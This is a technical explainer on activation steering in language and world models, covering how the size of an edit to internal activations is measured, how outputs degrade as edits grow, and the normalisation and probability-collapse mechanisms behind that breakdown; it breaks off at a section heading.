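# Edit size, activation norms and the breakdown of steered internal states

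## What is an edit to an internal state, and how is its size measured?

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour while it runs by altering some of the numbers it computes between input and output, leaving the input and the trained weights unchanged. Developers use steering to control language models, for instance to make one refuse harmful requests more reliably. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, use it to change an internal state, observe the effect on the output, and infer what the state represented. That inference depends on the size of the change, and the field has no single way of measuring that size.

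### Activations, the residual stream and normalisation

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces vectors of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer produces one activation for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, each activation has 4,096 entries. We can picture an activation h as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space, with a direction and a length. The length, or norm, is written ‖h‖ and is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

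Most current language models are transformers, whose activations form a running total, a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it. The vector tends to get longer with depth, so adding an edit of fixed length makes a smaller proportional change late in the network than early on.

Before a layer computes anything, it normalises its input. In the common version, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight:

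RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of entries, g is the list of learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. LayerNorm, an older version, first subtracts the average entry and then divides by the standard deviation. With either one, doubling every number in h does not change the layer's input. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each block normalises once before attention, the step that moves information between tokens, and again before a feed-forward network. The model normalises once more before it converts the last vector into scores for the next token. The running total itself stays unnormalised, so a vector added to it carries on into the later layers. The input to those layers depends on the size of the added vector relative to everything else in the total.

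### Adding a steering vector

The standard edit is an addition:

h ← h + αv

The steering vector v supplies a direction, and the coefficient α says how far to push along it. To find v, a researcher runs the network on two contrasting sets of inputs, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

For a "code safety" vector, μ₊ would be the mean activation on safe prompts and μ₋ the mean on malicious ones. The method relies on the hypothesis that networks represent high-level concepts as directions, so that moving an activation along a concept's direction adds more of that concept.

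Averaging removes what the two sets have in common, but not a systematic difference unrelated to the concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a difference by drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. A steering vector they built from means had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, where 1 would mean the two pointed the same way. Raising α on such a vector adds more of the topic along with more of the concept.

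### World models and their latent states

Researchers developed steering mainly on language models, but the same addition works on any network with internal vectors, including world models. A world model is a network trained to predict how an environment changes, often given an agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model's latent state as a summary of the information needed to predict the future.

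*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) applies a system called Dreamer to more than 150 tasks. Dreamer's latent state consists of a code and a memory. An encoder compresses the current image into the code, and a recurrent network updates the memory at each step using the last code and the last action. From the latent state, the model predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstructs the image.

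To produce a rollout, the model starts from one encoded observation and receives no further images. It predicts the next code from its memory, a separate network called the actor picks an action from the resulting state, the memory updates, and the cycle repeats. Dreamer's actor learns from these imagined sequences, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. Because each prediction feeds into later ones, both mistakes and corrections affect the rest of the rollout. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about three world models of quite different design.

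The actor chooses its action based on the latent state, so that state is the natural place to look for an explanation of the choice. If a simulated car brakes, a researcher might suspect that it does so because the latent state represents a pedestrian. One way to test this is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover "pedestrian present" from the activation. A successful probe shows that the activation contains this information, but not that the network uses it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore treats counterfactual behaviour as the stricter test. In the car example, the researcher would edit the state so that it represents an empty road and check whether the car still brakes.

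*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes an experiment that shifts a trained agent's activation along the direction that a probe associates with a given state, then checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as predicted. The experiment compares this with a shift of the same length in a random direction, because any large enough shift might change the action. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) combines probes with interventions on world models that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and concludes that the models use the game state that the probes recover.

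Liu and Chen write their edit as z* = z + δz, which is the steering formula with different letters. Their model tracks two discs that move and collide in a flat arena, and its latent state has 192 entries. They ran pairs of histories that were identical until a chosen moment, when one disc's velocity changed in only one of the two histories. They used the differences between the two latent states to construct the edits. After a single edit, the model had to continue for 12 steps on its own.

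### Four measures of size

The simplest measure is the raw coefficient, α, but it means little without the length of v, and conventions for that length differ. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves v at the length produced by subtracting the means. Xenos and colleagues scale v to length 1. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length at each layer, which makes α comparable between behaviours at that layer but not between layers or models. Similar coefficients can accompany very different vector lengths. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) calibrated steering vectors for two language models and chose coefficients of 15 and 10. The vectors at those settings had lengths of 210.8 and 20.2, a tenfold difference.

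Relative strength divides the length of the edit by the length of the activation that receives it:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

A ratio of 0.5 means the added vector is half as long as the activation. Researchers differ on which activation norm to divide by. Raj uses the average norm at the layer, so one number describes the whole intervention, while Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of each token's own norm. The choice matters when norms vary between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that the first token of a prompt has a norm unlike those of the other tokens in Llama and Qwen models, and that norms vary widely in most layers of Google's Gemma.

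A third measure is the angle through which the edit turns the activation. With h′ = h + αv for the edited activation,

cos θ = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva on seven language models supports measuring edits by angle. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on three inputs: the full activation, the activation rescaled to length 1, and the norm alone. Probes performed almost as well on the rescaled activations as on the full ones, but were near chance on the norm alone. For these concepts, the direction carries nearly all the information. *Angular Steering* (2025) shows that when the norm is also held fixed, as it is in some methods, adding a vector is the same operation as a rotation of less than 180 degrees.

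The coefficient α only loosely controls the angle by which an edit turns an activation, because the angle also depends on the activation's length. Adding a vector of length 50 at right angles to the activation turns an activation of length 50 by 45 degrees, but one of length 200 by 14 degrees. The same α can therefore turn one token's activation sharply and its neighbour's only slightly.

The last measure compares the edit with a change that the network makes by itself. Let h_A and h_B be the activations in two situations that differ in the respect under study, such as the same scene with an object on the left and then on the right. The distance between them is the natural difference, and the measure is

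ρ = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h_B − h_A‖

At ρ = 1, the edit moves the state as far as the real change would. Shih and colleagues computed ρ for their two calibrated vectors. They defined the natural difference as the gap between the activations on a prompt with ten correct worked examples and on the same prompt with the answers shuffled. The vectors were 77 and 26 times the median gap. Yao and colleagues use a similar measure in their method, capping each edit at the 90th percentile of the correction lengths in their training data.

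The ratio's usefulness depends on the reference pair. Two frames that differ in one object's velocity give a short reference distance, while two frames picked at random from different episodes give a long one, which makes almost any edit look small. Setting α = 1 doesn't guarantee a natural size either. When the inputs come in matched pairs, a difference-of-means vector is the average of the natural differences, but averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. The average vector is therefore never longer than the mean length of the individual differences, and it is usually shorter.

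A worked example compares the four measures. The activation has length 100, the added vector αv has length 50 and is at right angles to the activation, and the natural difference has length 20. In the last column of the table, the edit also has length 50 but points along h.

| Measure | Formula | Edit at right angles to h | Edit along h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | α | 1 if ‖v‖ = 50; 50 if ‖v‖ = 1 | the same |
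| Relative strength | \|α\| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Angle turned | θ, from cos θ above | 26.6° | 0° |
| Multiple of the natural difference | \|α\| ‖v‖ / ‖h_B − h_A‖ | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Whether the right-angled edit counts as large depends on the measure. The coefficient doesn't help, because the same edit could have a coefficient of 1 or 50, depending on the length of the vector it multiplies. The edit increases the activation's length only slightly, from 100 to √(100² + 50²), or about 112. It turns the activation by 27 degrees, which sounds moderate, and its relative strength is 0.5, which sounds somewhat larger. But it moves the state two and a half times as far as the state moves when the object really changes sides. If that natural difference were 80 instead of 20, the ratio would fall to about 0.6, while the activation's length, the angle and the relative strength would stay the same.

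Relative strength and angle disagree more sharply for the edit along h. Its relative strength is the same, but it doesn't change the activation's direction, so the next RMSNorm removes it entirely from that layer's input. The edit still lengthens the residual stream, which makes each later layer's update smaller relative to the stream.

For interpreting a state, the natural difference is the most relevant of the four measures, because only it refers to how the network's states vary. Ordinary variation can be a small fraction of an activation's length, as it is here, so an edit with low relative strength can still be larger than any change the network produces on its own.

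### The activation manifold

Even a natural-sized edit can move an activation to a place that ordinary inputs don't reach. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Questions about weekdays produce activations near this loop and leave the rest of a much larger space empty. The loop is an example of an activation manifold, the curved, low-dimensional region where activations from ordinary inputs lie. Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a video world model of a car in a valley, where the relevant geometry is that of the car's position.

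An edit could also start at Monday and move by exactly the distance from Monday to Tuesday, but straight out from the hoop into the hall. Its ratio ρ is 1, and the resulting state corresponds to no day. A longer edit in a well-chosen direction could land on Thursday. An edit's length limits how far off the manifold it can go, but doesn't determine whether it leaves the manifold.

Edits are difficult to use as evidence because a network will compute an output from any vector of the right dimension, including one that no input would produce. If a world model's rollout degenerates into flicker after an edit to an object's position, the flicker may result from damage to the state and reveal nothing about how the model represents position. A response to an edit is evidence about the model only if the edited state still represents something the rest of the network can use.

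Shih and colleagues trained a language model to write down the current state of a small puzzle after each move. They then edited the activation at one written state to flip a single hidden bit, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces of the same dimension. When they swapped the next move for a different one, the result changed to match.

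The two oversized steering vectors also changed the models' answers. At full length, they produced 54% and 82% of the gain from pasting in the correct-prompt activation at every remaining layer. Scaled down to the size of the natural difference, the shift that the correct examples themselves produce at that layer, they produced less than 2%. The full-length vectors were dozens of times larger than this shift, and it is much less clear what the activation represented after being pushed that far.

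## What happens to a language model as an edit grows?

To isolate the effect of size, researchers keep the model, layer and steering vector the same and vary only the coefficient. A plot of the response against edit size is called a dose-response curve. Such sweeps go back to Turner and colleagues (2023), who steered language models by adding the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who averaged that difference over many pairs of examples and named the method contrastive activation addition.

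Most of these curves have the same shape. A weak edit has no visible effect, a stronger one produces the intended behaviour, and an even stronger one produces repetition or nonsense. Researchers can learn what a direction means only from the middle range, whose width varies with the model, the layer and the behaviour.

### From no effect to repetition

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) traces the whole sequence for one direction in a Gemma model. The direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Without steering, the model answers questions about itself with a disclaimer that it is only a language model. Steering against this feature makes it speak as "we" instead. The experiment collected 36 answers at each coefficient.

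| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers using "we" | Answers flagged as degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |

Every answer uses "we" at both −200 and −400, but the text is still coherent at −200 and strongly repetitive at −400. The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) was 0.66 to 0.68 in the coherent range and fell to 0.24 at −400. The automatic detector flagged only 14% of the −400 answers because its rules detect only strict loops. The text also became repetitive at +400, with a ratio of 0.35, so an edit of this size damages the output in either direction.

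Judged by the "we" column alone, −400 would look as successful as −200. A score for the target behaviour can stay at its maximum while the text becomes incoherent, so a sweep also needs a measure of text quality. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) accounts for this by connecting the points on its curves only where a fluency score stays above 4.0. It steered a model toward seven types of question. The match with the target type rose with the coefficient for all seven, and fluency fell at large coefficients. The best match exceeded 0.9 for four types but reached only about 0.6 for another.

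A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in individual answers. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), behaviour scores for a steered Llama model with 8 billion parameters clustered at 1 (no effect) and 5 (complete effect), with few in between. A rising average may therefore mean that more answers have switched, rather than that each has changed a little. Some answers move in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of inputs where this happens, alongside a steerability score calculated from the average curve over multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5.

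### How researchers measure each stage

For free text, the usual instrument is another language model acting as a judge. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used a judge that gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). They combined the scores with a harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

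If any of the three scores is 0, the total is 0, so an answer that repeats the concept endlessly but ignores the question gets a total of 0. For each method, the best coefficient is the one with the highest average total.

The comparison covered 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Most of the steering methods edited layer 20. Stronger edits generally increased both the concept score and the side effects. On the smaller model, a difference-of-means vector at its best coefficient raised concept expression by 0.31 points but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Asking for the concept in the prompt raised concept expression by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01.

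The damage from a given coefficient also depended on the input. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the same difference-of-means edit increased concept expression as much as before, but its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A coefficient that is safe on the tuning prompts may therefore not be safe on others. Some weak edits slightly improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing their direction removed or reversed the improvement, so an edit too weak to show the target behaviour can still have effects specific to its direction.

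Perplexity is an easier way to measure damage. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token, so text to which the model assigns low probability has high perplexity. Perplexity can miss repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used a filter that discards an answer if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or has a perplexity above e⁵ (about 148) under the unsteered model. The filter removed about 24% of the results in experiments at layer 20 of Gemma 2.

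Stronger edits can cause damage that a judge reading one answer at a time would miss. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo 2 models at ten strengths toward four unwanted behaviours, such as hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Stronger edits generally produced more of the behaviour and less coherent text. In seven of eight combinations of model and behaviour, they also made answers to different prompts more alike.

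### Choosing a strength under a capability limit

Benchmark accuracy measures whether a steered model can still do unrelated tasks. Raj uses it to measure how much a model's behaviour can be changed for a fixed loss of capability. Raj tested seven behaviours in four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. All seven vectors at a layer have the same length, and Raj reports η, the strength of each edit relative to the average activation norm at that layer.

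Raj chooses the layer using only a behaviour score. Each test question offers two answers, one of which matches the behaviour, and the score is the probability the model gives the matching one. He scans every layer at α = −1 and α = +1, then tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. He measures capability only after fixing the layer, using three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (everyday plausibility).

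For each coefficient, he computes a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each of three benchmarks and takes the lower end of each interval. A coefficient is admissible if the worst of its three lower ends is no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points below zero, depending on the budget. He picks the admissible coefficient with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if none qualifies, and then tests that choice, unchanged, on new questions.

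Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases. With a budget of 1 point, only 24 cases had a usable edit. On new questions, 23 of those edits still changed the behaviour, but only 9 also stayed within the capability limit. With 3 points, 55 cases had a usable edit and 40 of those passed both tests. With 5 points, all 56 had one and 43 passed. The probability of the matching answer moved in the intended direction, up or down, by nearly the same average amount during selection (0.125) and on new questions (0.124). Capability was less predictable, although Raj notes that some failures at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals more than real damage.

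Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the target behaviour, so at these strengths the behavioural change comes from the learned direction, not the size of the edit.

The limit protected only the benchmarks Raj had included. With the 3-point budget, perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, although the 64-question test was large enough to confirm a drop in only 14 of the 56 cases. Both effects tended to grow with relative strength. For WikiText-2, the rank correlation with η was 0.82, where 1 would mean that a stronger edit always did more harm.

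Free-text answers revealed more problems with the same edits. Sycophancy rose with the coefficient as intended, with average scores of 1.35, 2.29 and 2.77 for negative, zero and positive steering on a scale from 0 to 4. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered it in the negative or positive direction. An edit can also pass three multiple-choice benchmarks and still keep the model from finishing some free-text answers. In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers under negative refusal steering and 5 of 24 under positive hallucination steering were unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

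### Uniform and targeted edits in larger models

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) ran sweeps on two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave each model a malicious system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

The uniform method adds the same vector to every token, and α sets the vector's length as a multiple of the gap between the average good and bad activations along the steering direction. Two targeted methods edit only the tokens whose activations fall on the bad side of a boundary between the two groups. One moves each of these activations to a fixed target value, α standard deviations beyond the average good activation. The other reflects them across the boundary, and α scales the reflection.

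The sweep on Qwen3.6-27B covered all 64 layers, and layer 32 worked best. The table gives the judge's scores (0 to 100) for layer 32 at the coefficients Herbster and colleagues selected.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no edit | 94 | 95 | 83 | 95 |
| Malicious prompt, no edit | 31 | 94 | 20 | 91 |
| Uniform edit | 80 (α = 5) | 93 | 71 (α = 3) | 95 |
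| Edit to a target value | 66 (α = 36) | 92 | 77 (α = 24) | 95 |
| Mirror edit | 54 (α = 4) | 93 | 78 (α = 4) | 95 |

At these settings, no method scores best on both traits, and coherence is nearly the same for all three. At high coefficients, coherence collapsed under uniform steering, while the targeted methods maintained it across the whole range. At the selected settings, the targeted methods also kept MMLU accuracy within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model, while uniform steering toward compassion lowered it.

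The comparison does not control for edit size. At its highest coefficients, uniform steering pushed activations about 50 standard deviations along the honesty direction and about 100 along the compassion direction. The targeted methods reached about 15 for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion, partly because they leave many tokens unedited. Their advantage may come from smaller edits as well as from a better choice of which tokens to edit. The targeted methods also depend on a well-placed boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary text fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target-value method edited it too, and MMLU accuracy dropped from 82.2% to 65.8%.

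Coherence scores can stay high at edit sizes that badly damage other abilities. Herbster and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B away from toxic language. Uniform steering at α = 3 gave a coherence score of 90.5, close to the 93.5 the model scored with a good prompt. They then compared the steered and unsteered models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where a win rate of 0.5 means no loss. The steered model's win rate was 0.37 at α = 1, 0.06 at α = 3 and 0.01 at α = 4. The two tests used different prompts and nearby but different layers (26 and 29), so their results are not exactly comparable. Even so, a researcher who relied on the coherence score would have placed the start of the damage at far too high an α.

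### Why one coefficient is mild at one layer and destructive at another

The residual stream is a running sum, so its length depends on how many layers have added to it. If n layer outputs all have length c and are at right angles to one another, their squared lengths add:

‖h‖² = n c², so ‖h‖ = c √n

*Transforming Rank* (2026) derives the same linear growth in squared length for a simplified network that normalises only the input to each layer. An added vector of fixed length therefore shrinks relative to the stream in proportion to 1/√n. The stream can grow faster when layers write in similar directions, because their outputs reinforce each other. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) addresses this by removing the part of each layer's output that points along the existing stream.

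In an ordinary transformer, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a coefficient that works late in the network may be far too strong near the start. Xenos and colleagues avoided this problem by sweeping relative strength from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using the same scale at every layer of three models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the norm roughly constant by rescaling the stream by one over the square root of the number of outputs added so far. A fixed coefficient would have a similar relative strength at most depths of such a model.

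Khan and colleagues reported that the activation norm in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 grew from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. They tested 100 sparse-autoencoder features at each of layers 20, 22 and 24, using the same grid of coefficients from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, 88 features reached this threshold, compared with 73 at layer 22. At layer 24, the text collapsed over so much of the grid that they excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attributed the collapse to the fixed grid applying roughly 2.5 times more force there. The right-angle model above predicts norm growth of only about 4% between layers 22 and 24, so the later layers must have been adding unusually long or strongly aligned outputs.

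Their explanation is hard to reconcile with their formula, which adds αv to the activation. If αv has a fixed length, an activation norm 2.5 times larger makes the edit 2.5 times smaller relative to the activation, so layer 24 should have been harder to disturb. If the experiment instead multiplied each coefficient by that layer's activation norm, the edit at layer 24 was 2.5 times longer but no larger relative to the activation. The collapse shows that coefficients do not carry over even between layers this close together, but it does not establish that the norm was the cause.

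Edits of equal relative strength can also have different effects at different depths. Raj steered one behaviour at a time with η fixed at 0.20 and measured the average change in the other six. The change peaked at about 0.036 around 42% of the way through the network and was between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths tested. The most responsive depth differs between models. Raj's procedure chose layers at 35% to 52% of the depth in the Llama and Mistral models, and at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5.

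The number of edited layers also matters. Deshpande and colleagues used steered text to train a detector of unfaithful answers. Steering one layer with a length-1 vector and a coefficient of 9 produced training data about as useful as steering every layer by the same method with a coefficient of 0.7.

### Do larger models break sooner?

A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports that the usable range of steering strengths disappeared as models grew. The post tests whether steering can make Gemma 3 models of several sizes wrongly answer "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. For each strength, the post measures how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five short Python problems the model still solved. The smaller models had a range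 of strengths at which they answered "owl" and could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent before they answered "owl".

This evidence is thin. The author tried only two more factual questions, on only the three smallest models, and found the same narrowing. The coding test had five problems, so one failure moves the score by 20 points. The first vector came from contrasting a single pair of words, both wrong answers. The author suspects that larger models store familiar facts more redundantly, which would make it unusually hard to steer them toward a false one, and also says the steering may have been unskilled. Commenters asked for more layers, more varied questions and better vectors. One had used a different steering method on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and had seen no clear limit with size.

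Larger studies disagree about how model size affects steering. Deshpande and colleagues compared the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2 in 16 combinations of behaviour and steering method, scoring success, coherence and diversity together. The smaller model did significantly better in eight, the larger in two, and six were inconclusive. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in the Pythia family, where the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, levelling off from 2.8 billion. *Mind the Performance Gap* found a 70-billion Llama model more robust to steering than the 8-billion one, but steering still reduced its coherence and accuracy. Earlier work reviewed in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no steady relationship between size and steerability.

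Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers compare models at the same layer number or at the same relative depth. Khan and colleagues found the 9-billion Gemma 2 easier to steer than the 2-billion one at layer 20, where 73 of 75 features reached the refusal threshold in the larger model, compared with 88 of 100 in the smaller. But layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model and three-quarters of the way through the smaller. At about 85% of the depth in each, 54 of 100 features reached the threshold in the larger model, compared with 73 of 100 in the smaller.

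## Why does a large edit break the computation?

Sweeps over the coefficient show that strong edits damage a model's output, but they don't show what goes wrong inside the model. Researchers have proposed four causes: normalisation shrinks the original content, probability becomes concentrated on a few tokens, later layers incorrectly process a state unlike those in training, and attention shifts away from the relevant tokens. A single edit can have all four effects at once. The evidence ranges from a mathematical proof to a curve that fits the data well. None of the four explains why a very small edit often does nothing, which seems to have a separate cause.

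### Normalisation shrinks the original content

Because each layer normalises its input, whatever an edit adds leaves less room for what was already there. If the edit is at right angles to the activation, the original content keeps this share of the normalised vector:

‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + ‖αv‖²)

For an activation of length 100, the shares are as follows. Their squares add up to 1.

| Length of edit | Total length | Share kept by original content | Share taken by edit |
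|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 141 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 316 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

With the longest edit, everything the network had worked out about the text reaches the next layer at a third of its usual strength.

The same arithmetic applies when one entry of the vector becomes very large. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives it for networks that generate video by removing noise step by step. An entry of size A shrinks the others to about 1/√(1 + A²/E) of their size, where E is the sum of the other entries' squares. In the paper's experiments, enlarging such entries at selected tokens weakened the updates that layers added to the residual stream.

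Later layers can't compensate for an overlong activation, because normalisation removes its length from their input. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* reports that a layer can match its output only to the average length across tokens, so its updates are too small wherever the residual stream is unusually long. An edit can easily make it that long. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured activation norms at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer texts. In the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation of the norm was at most 8.5% of the mean. An edit that is as long as the activation and at right angles to it increases the norm by 41%, or about five standard deviations.

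Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved what happens as α grows without limit (their Proposition 4.1). After an edit at some layer, the residual stream at the end of the network is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of the updates from all the later layers. Each of those layers works from a normalised input, so its update stays below a fixed bound however large α becomes. Only αv keeps growing. The final normalisation divides by the total length, and the other two terms shrink to nothing:

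Norm(h + αv + R(α)) → Norm(v) as α → ∞

The model then computes its next-token scores from v alone, so two prompts on unrelated subjects get the same prediction. For large negative α, it computes the scores from −v alone.

Experiments agree with this limit. As α grew, the steered models' cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the true next token) rose and then levelled off, as expected once the prediction stops changing. At α = 200, the most probable tokens under steering toward joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

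The proof does not establish how large α must be before the context fades, and dilution explains little of the damage from weaker edits. At a relative strength of 0.2, which Raj used in one experiment, an edit at right angles to the activation shrinks the original component by only 2% after normalisation. Aparin and Gaintseva found that when an edit had greatly changed an activation's direction, scaling the activation back to its original norm sometimes did more harm than leaving it long, so the extra length does not fully explain the damage either.

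### Probability collapses onto a few tokens

To analyse moderate strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has no attention or normalisation. It stores one freely adjustable vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1.

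The vocabulary divides into concepts of equal size that share no tokens, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. The analysis makes two further assumptions:

- Each token has one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
- Training has reproduced these probabilities perfectly.

Real text is messier, as the paper acknowledges: contexts mix concepts, and few abstract concepts match a fixed list of words.

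In this model, adding αv to the context's vector multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the total to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(α M(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(α M(z′))

The token's log-odds, M(z), is its average log-probability after the contexts that define the concept minus its average log-probability after the contrasting contexts. M(z) is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

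Suppose the target is joy, and the vocabulary has two joyful words with different log-odds:

| α | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | "happy" (M = 2) | All other words (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

"Happy" rises to about half of the probability and then gives way to "ecstatic". The rate of change explains why:

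dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M at strength α)

A token gains probability while its log-odds exceed the current average. Steering moves probability toward tokens with high log-odds, so the average rises until it exceeds the log-odds of every token except those with the highest value. By Theorem 3.3, most tokens gain probability and then lose it, and tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. Tokens with the highest log-odds gain probability throughout, and those with the lowest lose it throughout. Steering is useful in the range where the target concept has gained most of the probability but several of its words still share it.

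The concept as a whole behaves differently from its words. Its total probability never falls as α grows, and it follows an S-shaped curve. In the example, joyful words go from 10% to almost 100% while the choice among them narrows to one. This could explain why the Gemma model steered to speak as "we" still did so in every answer after its text had become repetitive. A concept that contains none of the extreme tokens loses all its probability in the limit. (The paper's commentary describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.)

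The result for cross-entropy concerns small edits. Near α = 0, the increase is

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² · (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

The formula has no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss, where the slope is zero. The desired effect, by contrast, starts out proportional to α. In the example, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the gain in joyful words from 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, while the added cross-entropy rises from 0.0022 to 0.0092. Weak edits therefore do little harm for what they achieve, and each further increase does more. The formula also implies that any steering must do some harm, but only to the training loss of a perfectly trained model, so it doesn't conflict with the small benchmark gains that Yang and colleagues saw from some weak edits.

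Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, using 12 concepts. The results support some predictions better than others:

- **Individual tokens.** Among the tokens that were most probable at α = 200, most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. When the edit was in a middle layer, the tokens that came to dominate did not generally have the highest log-odds as measured there. They did at the final layer. The simple model therefore describes the last step of the computation better than the layers before it.
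- **Cross-entropy.** On a million tokens of web text, it formed a U around α = 0 in every model and flattened at large α.
- **Concept probability.** A judge model looked for the concept in 32 completions of each of 12 prompts. The S-shape appeared more often than not, but edits to early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the others. In some cases punctuation became the most probable token. One curve for "evil" had a false early peak because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of it.

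A real transformer collapses less completely than the simplified model. In the simplified model, which has no normalisation, the gap between token scores grows without limit as the edit gets larger, and the token with the highest log-odds ends up with all the probability. Normalisation in a real transformer makes the scores settle at finite values determined by v, so several tokens may keep some probability. If the edit applies at every generated token, the model still samples from nearly the same few tokens each time, which would produce the repetition seen in sweeps.

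### Later layers misread unfamiliar states

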